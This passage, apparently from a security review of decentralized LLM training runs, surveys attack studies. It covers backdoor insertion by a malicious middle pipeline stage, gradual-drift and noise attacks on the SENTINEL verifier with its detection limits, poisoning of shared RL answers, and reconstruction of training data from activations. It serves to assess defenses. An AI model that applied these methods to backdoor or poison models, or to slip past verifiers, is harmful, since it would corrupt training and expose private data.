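Cryptographic proofs require no special hardware and would work even if every other participant were dishonest, but they are too slow to use for now. At the 986 seconds per token that Ong and colleagues cite, proving one participant's work in a single round of Covenant-72B, about 11.8 million tokens, would take about 370 years. This estimate is crude. A proof system can share some work among tokens, which would reduce the time, but the cited figure is for a much smaller model, and the proof would also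 have to cover the backward pass. INTELLECT-2's TOPLOC records take far less computation but work only for text that a model has generated, not for updates to the weights.

### What researchers found when they attacked such systems

Attack experiments provide some of the evidence missing from the operators' reports, although most use small models or study post-training. In the backdoor experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker controlled one middle stage of a model split by layers, but not the training data or the other stages. This was enough to insert the backdoor, whatever subject the model was learning.

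The result is directly relevant to IOTA and Pluralis-8B, because both gave middle layers to strangers. Their participants had less power than the attacker in the experiment, because several nodes held each section of the model and averaged their weights. Pretraining also continues for much longer after an early attack, which might weaken a backdoor. But Pluralis-8B had no test for backdoors. IOTA's later tests are meant to detect faked work, so an attacker who did the assigned work and added a small change might pass them.

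The most detailed experiments are Pluralis's tests of its own defense. Dolatabadi and colleagues showed how much a verifier depends on data from earlier steps. When it compared activations only with the current average for the stage, it caught every attacker, but 77 percent of its flags were false and the final error reached 6.25, compared with 3.83 when it used a running average over earlier steps. This result is relevant to IOTA, which compares a miner with others in its section but also checks whether the miner's output stays coherent over time.

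The SENTINEL paper also reports a test with attackers who knew the method and kept their own running average to drift gradually toward a chosen target. A quarter of the workers in each attacked stage used this strategy, and SENTINEL caught all of them. Without a defense, the same attack raised the error from 3.82 to 7.78. When attackers coordinated, the method worked until more than 60 percent of them acted together, after which false accusations increased sharply.

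In the main test, with 128 workers, SENTINEL caught 92 percent of the attackers who added random noise to their activations. With 256 workers and a larger share of attackers it caught 26 percent, and with a model of 1.2 billion weights it caught none. The noise did limited damage in all three tests, and the researchers had not retuned the method for the larger ones. Still, an operator could not assume that detection rates from a small test would hold for a model with 8 billion or 72 billion weights.

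*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which nodes share written answers and each updates its own copy of the model, so there are no gradients to average. Attackers needed only to contribute specially written answers. Within 20 rounds of training, more than 60 percent of the honest models' answers showed the behavior the attackers intended, and at times all of them did. Scoring answers only for correctness is not enough protection, because a correct answer can still contain unwanted text.

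This is relevant to INTELLECT-2, which also trained on answers from outsiders. Its validators checked whether the right model had produced the text, so they would probably have caught answers an attacker had written another way. The researchers also proposed two defenses, which stopped every attack in one of the categories they tested.

An attacker may also steal training data without damaging the model. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes how a participant who holds one stage can reconstruct training text from the activations it receives. None of the defenses in the table would prevent this, because the participant does its assigned work correctly. The risk was small for Pluralis-8B because its training text was already public, but a hospital or company that trained on private records in the same way would risk exposing them.

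None of these four studies tests Gauntlet's loss scores or Covenant-72B's scaling rule. The closest evidence is the much older test of norm clipping that Sun and colleagues ran on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. Templar's developers published their code and Covenant AI released intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers could try a similar attack on a language model without interfering with a live run.
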